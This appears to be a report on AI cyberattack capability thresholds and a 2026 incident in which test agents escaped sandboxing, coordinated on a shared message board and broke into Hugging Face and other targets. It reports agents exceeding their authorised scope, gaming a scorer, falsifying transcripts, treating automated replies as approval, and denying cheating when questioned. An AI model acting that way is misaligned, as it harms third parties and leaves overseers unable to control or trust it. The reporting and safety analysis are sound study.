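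The results of an outside test are less uniform, with a large improvement on some tasks and almost none on others. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tasks. On 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Astra solved 63 percent of the challenges labelled Easy, compared with Sol's 14 percent, and 39 percent of those labelled Hard, compared with 17. Neither model solved any labelled Elite. On tasks that test whether a model can avoid detection, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51.

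Irregular also saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, since a browser can be hardened without being fully hardened, but it makes Astra's rating depend on how strictly one reads "hardened". The word "many" also leaves room for judgement.

The scores on either side of OpenAI's line between High and Critical don't show where it is. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives scores on ExploitGym, a test of exploit-building, of 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, 42.4 for Astra and 48.5 for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI rates the first High and the other two Critical. Three scores can't rule out a jump somewhere, but a reader who didn't know the ratings would have little reason to draw a line between 32.1 and 42.4.

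The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls strict enough for that level. In August OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls, and by September it judged the safeguards good enough for release. Meanwhile it was rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision may be sensible after three years, but Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for new biological weapons when its models were close to reaching it.

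### Other companies' thresholds

Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This threshold describes how much damage would follow, unlike OpenAI's, which describe what a model can do. A model that can automate a whole attack on a fairly well protected network is High by OpenAI's definition, but deciding whether it also crosses Google DeepMind's threshold would require estimating the expected harm, as with biological weapons.

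As in biology, better defences could bring a model back below this kind of line even if the model itself hasn't changed. Better defences affect OpenAI's lines less directly, though the standard for "hardened" presumably gets stricter as defences improve.

Anthropic made the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack, and its policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. An earlier version described the danger but left the threshold and the required safeguards undecided, and the new one dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues note that the company still tests for cyberattack abilities, but no result would commit it to adding safeguards.

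### How a smooth rise can look sudden

The first full completions, in April 2026, looked like a jump from nothing to something. Arithmetic can produce such a jump from steady improvement. Suppose a model succeeds at each of the 32 steps with the same probability p, independently of the others, and an attempt ends at the first failure. Then

chance of finishing = p³²

average number of steps completed = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

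| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the model's success rate per step from 80 to 90 percent halves its failures, but it still almost never finishes the 32-step attack. Raising the rate from 90 to 98 percent increases its chance of finishing from 3 percent to better than even. If f is the chance of failing a step, the chance of finishing is roughly e^(−32f), which becomes substantial once f falls to about 1 in 32. For a ten-step attack, the same would happen at about 1 in 10. The apparent threshold therefore depends on how long an attack the testers chose to build.

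The real results fit this model only loosely. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which under the model implies about a 95.3 percent chance of success per step and a 21 percent chance of finishing, but it finished none of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies 97.6 percent per step and a 46 percent chance of finishing, and it finished three. Either shortfall could be bad luck, but both would also make sense if some later steps are much harder than the rest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that a Chinese model called GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If one step is stopping a model, learning to do it could produce a jump that couldn't be predicted from its average.

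Anterola and colleagues propose that the first full completion of The Last Ones should trigger stronger safeguards at every company. They regard the change from zero completions to some as a "genuine capability-regime transition". But a model that succeeds at 90 percent of steps would have about a 29 percent chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, and a 97 percent chance in a hundred. The same model could therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on how many attempts the testers made.

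The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky run from misleading testers. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success always meets that condition, however many attempts fail. The proposal does require testers to fix the number of attempts and the token budget beforehand, and a yes-or-no line is easy to audit. The line could work as a tripwire, but there is no reason to think that danger begins there.

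### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

AI researchers have argued over a more general version of this question since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their definition, under which an ability is emergent if models perform no better than chance below a certain scale and much better above it. Their examples included multi-step reasoning. If abilities do appear this way, testing small models could lead people to underestimate the danger of large ones.

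In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps might be a "mirage" caused by how researchers score the models. If a model gets credit for a sum with a five-digit answer only when every digit is right, an increase in its accuracy per digit from 50 to 90 percent raises its score from 3 to 59 percent. When they used smoother measures, such as the probability the model gave to each correct piece of text, the jumps largely disappeared.

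*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this explanation on multiple-choice exams. It compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and replaced right-or-wrong marking with two smooth measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The other was the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. With four options, the score is 0.75 if the model gives each option the same probability and 0 if it gives the correct one a probability of 1. Both measures still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain point, then improved. So scoring doesn't explain every jump, at least on these exams. But nobody had calculated that point beforehand; it was found by looking at the results.

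Later work has advanced the debate but not settled it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says such abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models, and asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer measure shows it rising smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that even a smooth measure has to be interpreted in light of what mastering the task requires. It also discusses a finding by Lu and colleagues that supposedly emergent abilities come from a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. Such an ability could appear because someone wrote a better prompt, with no change to the model.

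A jump can be real whether or not anyone could have predicted it. For the owner of a network, a complete takeover is different from an attack that fails at step 31, so a jump in completions matters even if it results from arithmetic. In March 2026, someone who knew that Opus 4.6 averaged half the steps of The Last Ones could have guessed that completions were close, while knowing only that no model had ever finished it would have given them almost no basis for a forecast. Even the smoother measures gave incomplete warning, since the April models also exceeded AISI's time-horizon trends. Because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, Stelling and colleagues want companies to build safety margins into their thresholds.

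### What makes the harm gradual or abrupt

The harm from better cyberattack AI may be gradual, abrupt or both, depending on what one measures. One possible measure is the average price of a successful attack. AISI puts the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6. If every run cost that much and an attacker could keep trying, a completed attack would cost on average about $107,000 at 80 percent success per step, $2,500 at 90 percent, $440 at 95 percent and $160 at 98 percent. The biggest drop in price comes early, while the chance of finishing a run still looks negligible.

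But an attacker can retry freely only if nobody notices the failures. Against a defended network, one failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the attack. The chance of succeeding on the first try then matters most, and it stays low until capability is high, then rises steeply.

Total losses would probably grow more gradually, and the increase might be hard to detect. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so AI could add $50 billion a year without moving the total outside that range. However, a single attack that disabled a hospital network or a power grid would be abrupt. OpenAI's two levels roughly follow this division, since High is about making existing kinds of harm more likely and Critical is about a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

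Defenders also change what a given model can do. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (Mehraj, Reuters, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has begun to release fixes. Each fix removes an opportunity for every attacker, whatever model they use.

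Access can change much faster than capability. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyberattack ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It cautions that open-weight models may not match the April jump as quickly. When one does, its release will immediately give attackers an ability that had been behind company safeguards, and the developer will not be able to take it back.

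## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: danger that depends on behaviour

The AI agents that attacked real organisations in July 2026 had not been told to, unlike the models in The Last Ones. An agent is a model that works on its own for hours or days, running commands and reading the results. The largest attack, by agents that OpenAI was testing, hit Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI could have inferred from capability scores that its agents were able to carry out this attack, but the scores gave it no way to infer that they would do so.

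### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of exploit-building. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

From 7 July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work alone, without the internet. Some agents that were stuck discovered that they shared an internal software store with the others and began leaving messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack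 on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment for the investigation.

Their figure of 700 out of 1,200 depends on which agents are counted. Most agents in the experiment never found the board, so at most about 4 percent of all of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90 percent joined. OpenAI also found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that its models had never solved, which make up only 22 percent of the test. An agent with a solvable task, or one that never found the board, was much less likely to attack anyone.

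The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes the test and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped private files on Hugging Face would show how to get past this check.

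An analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found signs of this motive in 97. It was the main motive for about 60 percent, while about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the search for solutions more, and Wijk and colleagues admit that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. In both cases the agents wanted a passing score, but the attack could not help them get one because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, which they already had.

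Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One called it "outside intended scope" but carried on because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A few refused to take part. Agents taking part in the break-in also rejected a plan to email the owner of a dataset, on the grounds that this would manipulate a real person. None of the agents alerted a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts the investigators found at most six that considered it.

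The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They caught it making mistakes, and since copies of Sol had joined the attack, they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The broad course of events is well documented, but the percentages for motives are rough.

### The tests at AISI

AISI found that something similar had happened in its own tests later the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

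Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These percentages are a poor guide to what either model would do in a fresh run, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused, and most of the actions trace back to that agent.

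AISI had turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but OpenAI notes that the instructions didn't explain what the agents could and couldn't do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had all they needed to solve the task properly.

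AISI has since used what it learned from earlier incidents to test models in simulations, where an attack can't reach live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports AISI's results for a pre-release version of Astra. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

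Astra's cyber classifiers were off in this test too. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model had no internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

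These percentages depend on both how often a model tries to attack and how often it succeeds, so the increase from Sol to Astra could reflect more attempts, more skill or both.

Astra did better than Sol, however, in OpenAI's own tests, which simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind its staff give to agents. Astra drew about half as many serious flags, and OpenAI calls it "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results could be right. In everyday coding, a model rarely faces a string of failures with an attack as the obvious way forward, so it can behave better in everyday work and still behave worse in that situation. An estimate of how likely Astra is to misbehave therefore has to specify the situation.

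### Why no single capability level marks the danger

An agent can cause this kind of harm only if it has a way to reach a target, tries to attack it and has the skill to succeed. So for a single run,

chance of harm = chance of access × chance of an attempt, given access × chance of success, given an attempt

Suppose every agent has access, one in ten tries to attack, and half of those succeed. Then 10,000 runs produce 500 break-ins. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses in production. A 100-fold drop would reduce the 500 break-ins to five without any change in the model's ability. Even if every attempt then succeeded, there would be only ten break-ins.

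Under a capability threshold, the setup with 500 break-ins and the setup with five would count as equally dangerous. Even five in 10,000 is significant, because a public service might handle a million such runs, which at that rate would produce 500 break-ins.

The agents got internet access in different ways. AISI gave it to its agents on purpose. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration error left a test environment open to the internet, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI had tried to block internet access, but its agents found previously unknown flaws in the software store. Access in that case was partly a result of capability, since less capable agents would not have reached the internet.

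Capability thresholds are still useful. A model that can't carry out an attack isn't dangerous in this way, whatever its propensities, so a developer can use capability tests to rule the danger out. OpenAI can no longer do that with Astra, which it has rated Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI now has to rely on what the model tends to do and what it can access.

Critical mass also depends on several conditions, as the wide tank at Tokaimura showed, so that alone doesn't set AI apart. The difference is that in physics a function connects the conditions, so someone who knows the shape, density, surroundings and water content can calculate k for an arrangement that nobody has ever built.

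By comparison, the equation for agents only organizes measurements. Each of its factors has to be measured in the situation one wants to predict, and the factors affect one another. A reflector around a uranium sphere changes how many neutrons escape, but not the uranium's density. On the message board, the share of agents taking part in the attack climbed quickly from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent once one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The new access changed what the agents were inclined to do, even though the models stayed the same. Nobody had an equation that could have predicted this sharp transition.

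There was some feedback in this, because each discovery on the board drew in more agents, and they made further discoveries. That is closer to a chain reaction than anything in AI help with biological weapons. But the number of agents available to recruit was limited, and the attack faded after many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down.

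### Measuring something that may recognise the test

Unlike uranium, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Tests can contain many clues that reveal this to the model, such as the wording of the task, odd file names or a company that doesn't exist. This evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that a model had become more likely to mention in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over one experimental training run. This figure excludes any awareness the model didn't put into words, and the model is now old.

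For the 2026 tests of Astra, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its 54,000-task comparison. AISI calls "simulation awareness" the main limitation of its supply-chain results, meaning that Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real. It isn't clear whether this would raise or lower the 29.2 percent figure. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it has concluded that nobody can get hurt. The targets in the July runs were real, but AISI could not establish when the agents understood this, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed.

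The Hugging Face agents knew they were in a test and behaved badly because they were trying to pass it. This complicates the usual worry that a model will behave well in tests and badly outside them.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. Some expected the scorer to read their transcripts and found ways to falsify them. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained altered entries. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials and easy to spot, but they might have missed subtler ones. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer and seldom thought about hiding anything from people, but altered transcripts could still mislead an investigator who has to rely on them. Fermi did not have this problem with the pile, which could not falsify the readings from his indium foil.

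Asking the models about their behaviour isn't reliable either. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests by doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

The remaining source is the models' written reasoning, which has been the best so far and provides most of what is known about the agents' motives at Hugging Face. But OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's in adversarial tests, even though Astra is less likely to break restrictions. If the next model mentions tests less often, it may be less aware of them, or it may just write down less of what it has worked out.

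Bad conduct in a test is much easier to interpret than good conduct. The July incidents prove that agents can do these things under some conditions, and AISI can recreate those conditions to see whether a new model does the same. AISI says this approach can be greatly expanded, but that finding kinds of failure not seen in earlier models remains an "urgent and open technical question".

### The missed signs and the response

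OpenAI's record before July looked better than it was. An agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and an agent reached the internet two weeks later. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the software store. OpenAI's security team fixed one flaw and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and the company restarted its tests. The people leading that response didn't know about the board, and by 8 July the agents had a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

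Detection was slow even during the attack. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarms went off only on 19 July, after agents had turned back to its own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. The company linked this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

OpenAI then locked away the research model. In August, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. When OpenAI trains or tests a model of Sol's level or above with tools, it now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. After a severe alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

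OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be partly hindsight, since the company had improved its monitors on this kind of behaviour during the investigation.

Other organisations stopped work too. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alarm on 28 July and has since been adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

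OpenAI's measures soon failed. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had again got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The same month, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. So OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it tended to behave, although it had released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating for its capabilities.

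OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, with stricter safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. On 1 December AISI published results for a new simulated network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

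AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI also kept the models off the internet this time. The models were told to attack, so their success is evidence of their skill but not of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would attack without being asked.

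Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with advice largely about access, telling organisations to take outdated systems offline and disconnect anything that doesn't need the internet. Days earlier, a cyberattack had disabled online services at the country's Department for Work and Pensions. Engadget calls the attack AI-powered, but as of 1 December the government hadn't said who was behind it, so there is no basis yet for counting it among the cases where agents acted on their own.

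## What a clean record proves under each kind of threshold

The fissile-material plants ran for ten years without a reported accident, and OpenAI's record with its agents looked good until July 2026. Neither record turned out to be worth much. The value of a clean record depends on how likely the same quiet period would have been if the danger were real. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × (chance of a quiet period if there is danger ÷ chance of one if there is none)

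A 20 percent chance of danger means odds of 1 to 4. If a dangerous system would have been just as likely as a safe one to have a clean record, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If a dangerous system would almost certainly have caused trouble by now, the fraction is close to 0 and the odds fall sharply. The four cases below use invented numbers to show how much the answer can vary.

### A known limit

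Suppose a vessel holds 60 percent of the critical mass for its shape, contents and surroundings. The 40 percent margin makes it safe, and that margin is the same after ten years without an accident as it was on the first day. A vessel at 95 percent would also have gone ten years without an accident, so the record adds nothing to what the calculation shows about the limit. An operator who wants to go up to 70 percent doesn't need to consult the record.

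The record is instead evidence about whether people know what the vessel contains. To go critical, the vessel would have to hold two thirds more than the amount logged. If a plant has filled such vessels 1,000 times without an accident, the bound for zero events puts the share of fills with an error that large below about 0.3 percent. This bound is useful if errors keep happening at the same rate. At Mayak in 1965, the label was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

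### An unknown sharp threshold

Now suppose an AI developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a danger threshold lies within the next ten doublings of capability, with 5 percent for each doubling. Suppose also that crossing it would cause an immediate, obvious disaster. After six doublings without one, the developer can rule out 30 of the original 100 percentage points. Of the 70 that remain, 20 belong to the last four doublings and 50 to everything beyond them. The chance of a disaster within the ten doublings has fallen from 50 percent to 20/70, or about 29 percent.

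But the next-step risk, the probability that the next doubling crosses the threshold given that no earlier one did, has risen from 5 percent to 5/70, or about 7 percent. The same thing happens when someone searches ten drawers for a letter that may not be in the desk. Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk at all, but more likely that it is in the next drawer.

Whether and how fast the next-step risk rises depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities the developer started with. If those probabilities halve at each doubling (25 percent, 12.5 percent and so on), the risk falls from 25 percent to under 1 percent. If they grow in the ratio 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the risk rises much faster than it does with equal probabilities. In all three cases, the probabilities for the ten doublings add up to about 50 percent.

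| Quiet doublings so far | Next-step risk, even weights | Next-step risk, halving weights | Next-step risk, growing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 25% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 7.1% | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 8.3% | 0.2% | 12% |

The record is only weak evidence about which column is right. Six doublings without incident had a 70 percent chance under even weights and a 51 percent chance under halving weights, which favours even weights by only about 1.4 to 1. A developer who started with equal confidence in both weightings would now put the risk of the next step at about 4.5 percent.

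If the developer assigns each doubling half the probability of the one before, a clean record is reassuring only because the developer also allowed a 50 percent chance that the threshold is far away or doesn't exist. Someone who was certain of a threshold, and assigned 50 percent to the first doubling, 25 percent to the second and so on, would still face a 50 percent risk at the next doubling after any number of doublings without incident.

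Taking smaller steps doesn't remove the risk. With even weights, a tenth of a doubling carries a risk of about 0.7 percent after six doublings without incident, but ten such steps add up to the same 7 percent as one full doubling. Small steps help if something measurable changes on the way to the threshold, as the neutron count did at Chicago Pile-1, or if crossing by a little does less harm than crossing by a lot.

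### Danger that rises gradually

A clean record is much stronger evidence of safety if a dangerous system would have caused small accidents first. Suppose a dangerous system would cause one minor incident a year on average and a safe one none. The chance that the dangerous system gets through three years without an incident is e^(−3), or about 0.05, so a clean three-year record multiplies the odds of danger by that amount. A 50 percent probability of danger falls to just under 5 percent, and a 20 percent probability falls to about 1 percent.

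This works only if people notice the incidents. If they notice half, the multiplier is 0.22 and the 50 percent suspicion falls only to 18 percent. At OpenAI, anyone counting only break-ins would have recorded May 2026 as a quiet month, despite the warning signs.

The system also has to stay the same. If the developer replaces its model every year, three quiet years amount to one quiet year for each of three models. Unless the models share the same faults, the newest model's quiet year only reduces its odds of danger to 0.37 times what they were.

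### Harm that is delayed or hidden

A developer could also cross a threshold without knowing it. Suppose a crossing has visible effects within a year only 20 percent of the time, and the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it has already crossed. The chance of a year without visible effects is 80 percent if it has crossed and 100 percent if it hasn't. After such a year, the odds of a crossing fall from 1:4 to 1:5, so the developer's estimate drops only to about 17 percent.

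How much further quiet years lower the suspicion depends on why the harm stays hidden. If each year brings a new 20 percent chance of discovery, ten quiet years reduce the suspicion to under 3 percent. But if one crossing in five shows within a year and the other four never show, the suspicion stays at 17 percent however long the quiet lasts. An AI system that recognises tests and behaves well in them could produce the second pattern.

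### When a catastrophe may already be under way

*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié 2026, forthcoming in the *Review of Economic Studies*) models a planner who controls a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of people with a disease. If the stock exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that happens only after a random delay. The planner can observe the catastrophe but not the trigger.

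Earlier economic models mostly avoided this problem. In some, the planner learns immediately whether a level triggers the catastrophe, so every level reached without one is safe, as in the example of the ten doublings. In others, the catastrophe is certain, and the planner can only postpone it or reduce the damage. If the catastrophe can come some time after the threshold is crossed, the planner doesn't know which of these situations applies.

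Liski and Salanié measure this uncertainty with the "legacy of the past", the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

legacy = 1 − (1 − F)/S

F is the prior probability that the threshold lies below the highest level reached so far. S is the probability, calculated from the same prior, of getting this far without a catastrophe. If there is no delay between trigger and catastrophe, S equals 1 − F and the legacy is zero. Delays make S larger, because a catastrophe may have been triggered but not yet happened.

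In the example with even weights, F is 30 percent after six doublings. If the delay averages five years and the latest doubling was a year ago, the legacy depends on how quickly the doublings came.

| Pace of the six doublings | Legacy |
|---|---|
| One every five years | 8% |
| One every year | 18% |
| All six at once | 26% |

So developers with the same capability and equally clean records can have very different chances of already being in trouble. If the developer in the middle row paused for five years and nothing happened, its legacy would fall from 18 to 8 percent. In the model without delays, the developer would learn nothing from a pause.

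The best response to a legacy depends on whether lowering the stock would reduce the damage. If the damage hardly depends on the stock when the catastrophe strikes, the planner keeps raising the stock before stopping. A larger legacy then leads to a higher stopping point, because the benefits may soon be gone anyway. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In one of their simulated pandemics, the planner would stop at an infection level of 50 if certain that nothing had been triggered, but at 110 if certain that the health system would collapse.

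If the damage grows steeply with the stock, the planner should first reduce the stock and then wait. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy fades and the stock can rise again. In a second simulation, infections start at 230. The planner imposes a complete lockdown, then relaxes it gradually and lets infections return to 230. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the final number of infections.

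Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy might explain why Sweden had looser Covid-19 rules than Finland and Norway. They didn't measure those beliefs, so this is only an illustration. To derive their results, they assume that the threshold's hazard rate, the continuous version of next-step risk, never falls as the stock rises, which is true for even weights but not for halving weights.

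The examples come from disease and climate policy, but the question about retreat also applies to AI. A company can withdraw a model from its own service if it suspects that it has crossed a threshold. It can't withdraw open weights after releasing them, so caution at that point would achieve much less.

### Choosing the most pessimistic prior

The conclusion in the unknown-threshold example depends heavily on the prior, and few people could defend a complete prior. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same difficulty, especially when the software has never failed. Researchers, many of them at City, University of London, have developed a partial solution called conservative Bayesian inference.

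*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains how the method works. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, such as being 80 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion given the operating record. For a claim that the failure rate is below some limit, Zhao and colleagues prove that this prior puts all its weight on two failure rates, one that meets the engineering goal and one that doesn't.

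Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give an example with self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatality per 100 million miles. Under standard statistics, showing with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car does at least as well requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires only 69 million if the assessor was already 90 percent confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers.

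Most of that confidence comes from the prior. A car slightly worse than the target would have nearly an even chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the clean record only about doubles the odds that the car is safe enough, from 9:1 to 19:1.

The doubt about the original safety claim matters most when a system is new. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90 percent of new airliner models have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10 percent have a one in 100 chance. A passenger who can't tell which kind a new model is should estimate the risk at about one in 1,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the bad models, so making the good ones safer would barely reduce it.

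A clean record lowers the risk estimate slowly. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers an assessor who is 80 percent confident that the chance of an accident per mission is at most one in 100,000. Because of the remaining doubt, the assessor needs about 1,000 missions without an accident before the conservative estimate falls to one in 10,000, which is still ten times the claimed limit.

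### When more successful tests lower confidence

These calculations usually assume that one test's result doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, a failure can make another failure more likely on the next test, so failures and successes both cluster. At the extreme, every test in a series has the same result. A system that fails one time in 1,000 on average would then have a 99.9 percent chance of passing the whole series, however long it was.

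In one application of the model, a nuclear protection system has a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and its tests are assumed to have a 5 percent chance of being positively correlated. As the system passes more tests, conservative confidence that it meets the target rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that a system is good and fails once in 100,000 tests, and a 20 percent chance that it is bad and fails once in 1,000. The tests are independent in both cases. There is also a 5 percent chance that the system is bad but all its tests have the same result.

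| Tests passed without a failure | Confidence that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 9% |

If the tests are independent, passing the first few thousand rules out most bad systems. After that, the perfect record starts to look suspicious. Even the good system should have failed about five times in 500,000 tests, so the more likely explanation is that the tests can't reveal failures. They may be too easy, or the people or software marking them may have missed failures.

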